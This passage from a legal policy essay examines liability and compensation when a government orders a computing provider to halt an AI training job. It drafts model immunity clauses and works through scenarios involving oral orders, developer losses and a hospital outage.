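Copying the PREP Act's injury program would give the provider certainty but, judging by the program's record, could leave most people who are harmed without compensation. Section 202(c) lets regulators spread costs among grid users, but AI computing has no similar group of customers who all benefit from a halt.

Congress used another method for the swine flu vaccination program of 1976. People injured by the vaccine had to sue the United States instead of the manufacturer, and the government could then recover what it paid from any negligent participant. This keeps some pressure on firms to be careful, but it compensates only people who would have had a valid claim anyway. A provider that stopped a computing job carefully was not negligent, so an injured patient would have no claim.

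A law on halts would therefore need to compensate people for certain harms, whether or not anyone was at fault. If it gave them a right to sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, they would be paid from a permanent fund for judgments against the government and would not have to wait for Congress to appropriate the money. But the agency would not pay from its own budget, so the cost would do little to discourage unnecessary orders.

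Whether to compensate the developer is a harder question. The public should not pay for a developer's missed product launch if its model was attacking hospitals. But Congress could let the developer claim losses up to a fixed limit if a court finds that the agency had no lawful basis for the halt, much as a company wrongly restrained by an injunction can claim on the bond.

### Two model clauses

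A clause built on section 707 could be one sentence:

> No person is liable for damages or penalties for any act or omission that results directly or indirectly from compliance with an order under this Act, even if a court later holds the order invalid.

A conditional clause would need more:

> (1) A person who receives a written order under this Act is not liable for damages or penalties for stopping the work that the order names, preserving its data or restarting it, so far as this was reasonably necessary to carry out the order in the time allowed. If a court sets the order aside, the protection still covers anything the person did before learning of the ruling.
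>
> (2) The protection does not cover gross negligence, willful misconduct, antitrust claims or refunds for computing that the person did not supply.
>
> (3) The United States must pay for physical injuries that the halt causes and for the reasonable cost of keeping an essential service running during it. The person who receives the order and the customer whose work it names may not claim these payments.

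The first clause is easier for a provider's lawyer to apply on short notice. The second requires the provider to prove more, and a developer could often force a trial over what was "reasonably necessary".

### A halt before the order arrives

Suppose an official calls the provider at 10 p.m. and asks it to stop the developer's job. The provider stops it immediately, and a written order arrives at 8 a.m. The developer loses ten hours on 20,000 chips, worth $600,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The sudden stop also wipes out three days of unsaved progress, worth another $4.32 million.

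Under the section 707 clause, the provider's protection before 8 a.m. depends on whether a court treats the call as an order, and *Eastern Air Lines* would offer some support for that reading. If the court disagreed, the provider could argue that the order would have destroyed the unsaved progress the next morning anyway. That argument fails if the extra time would have let the developer save its work, and it does not help with the ten hours.

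The conditional clause is worse for the provider here because it expressly requires a written order. A cautious lawyer would tell the provider to leave the job running until 8 a.m., which is the delay that immunity is supposed to prevent. The clause therefore needs another sentence protecting a provider for up to 24 hours after it verifies an oral order from a designated official. The protection should last for those 24 hours even if the official never sends the written version, since the provider cannot control whether the official does so.

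Neither clause applies if nobody calls and the provider stops the job because its own staff think the model is dangerous. One argument for protecting the provider in that case is that it may notice the danger first, but it often cannot see enough to judge. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing the job has used, but it cannot verify details such as the training data without access to the customer's code and data. A provider could also use an immunity for sincere mistakes to hold back a competitor.

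Congress could let the agency approve such a halt afterward, on the model of the Attorney General's certifications under the 2008 surveillance law, but that would make the provider's protection depend on an official's favor. It seems better to leave these halts to the provider's contract and ordinary negligence law. The contract usually allows the provider to suspend a dangerous customer, and a court applying negligence law can take the emergency into account.

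### The hospital's loss

Assume now that a written order arrives first and that stopping the job takes down the hospital's scheduling software. The hospital spends $200,000 on temporary staff and loses $500,000 in income from canceled appointments. One patient is injured because her treatment is late.

The section 707 clause probably bars the hospital's claim for all $700,000, and nobody else has to pay for that loss. The hospital might have lost anyway under the usual rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss. The clause's wording also covers the patient's claim, but a court that followed the Federal Circuit's reading of section 707 could decide that the clause protects the provider only from its customers. So the broad clause may leave the patient unpaid, and the provider still can't be sure it is protected from her claim.

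Under the conditional clause, the provider is immune for the outage if it could not have kept the hospital's software running in the time allowed. If it could have, it is not immune, and the patient can sue it for negligence. In both cases the government pays for the patient's injury and the hospital's $200,000. The hospital bears the $500,000 itself unless it can overcome the usual rule against such claims.

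The government's payment could discourage hospitals from keeping a backup, because they would expect to recover the cost of temporary staff. Perez proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of essential services during an AI-related interruption. A hospital, for example, would have to be able to triage patients. Existing law imposes no such duty. If Congress created one, it could limit the payment to costs that a hospital would have had even with the required backup.
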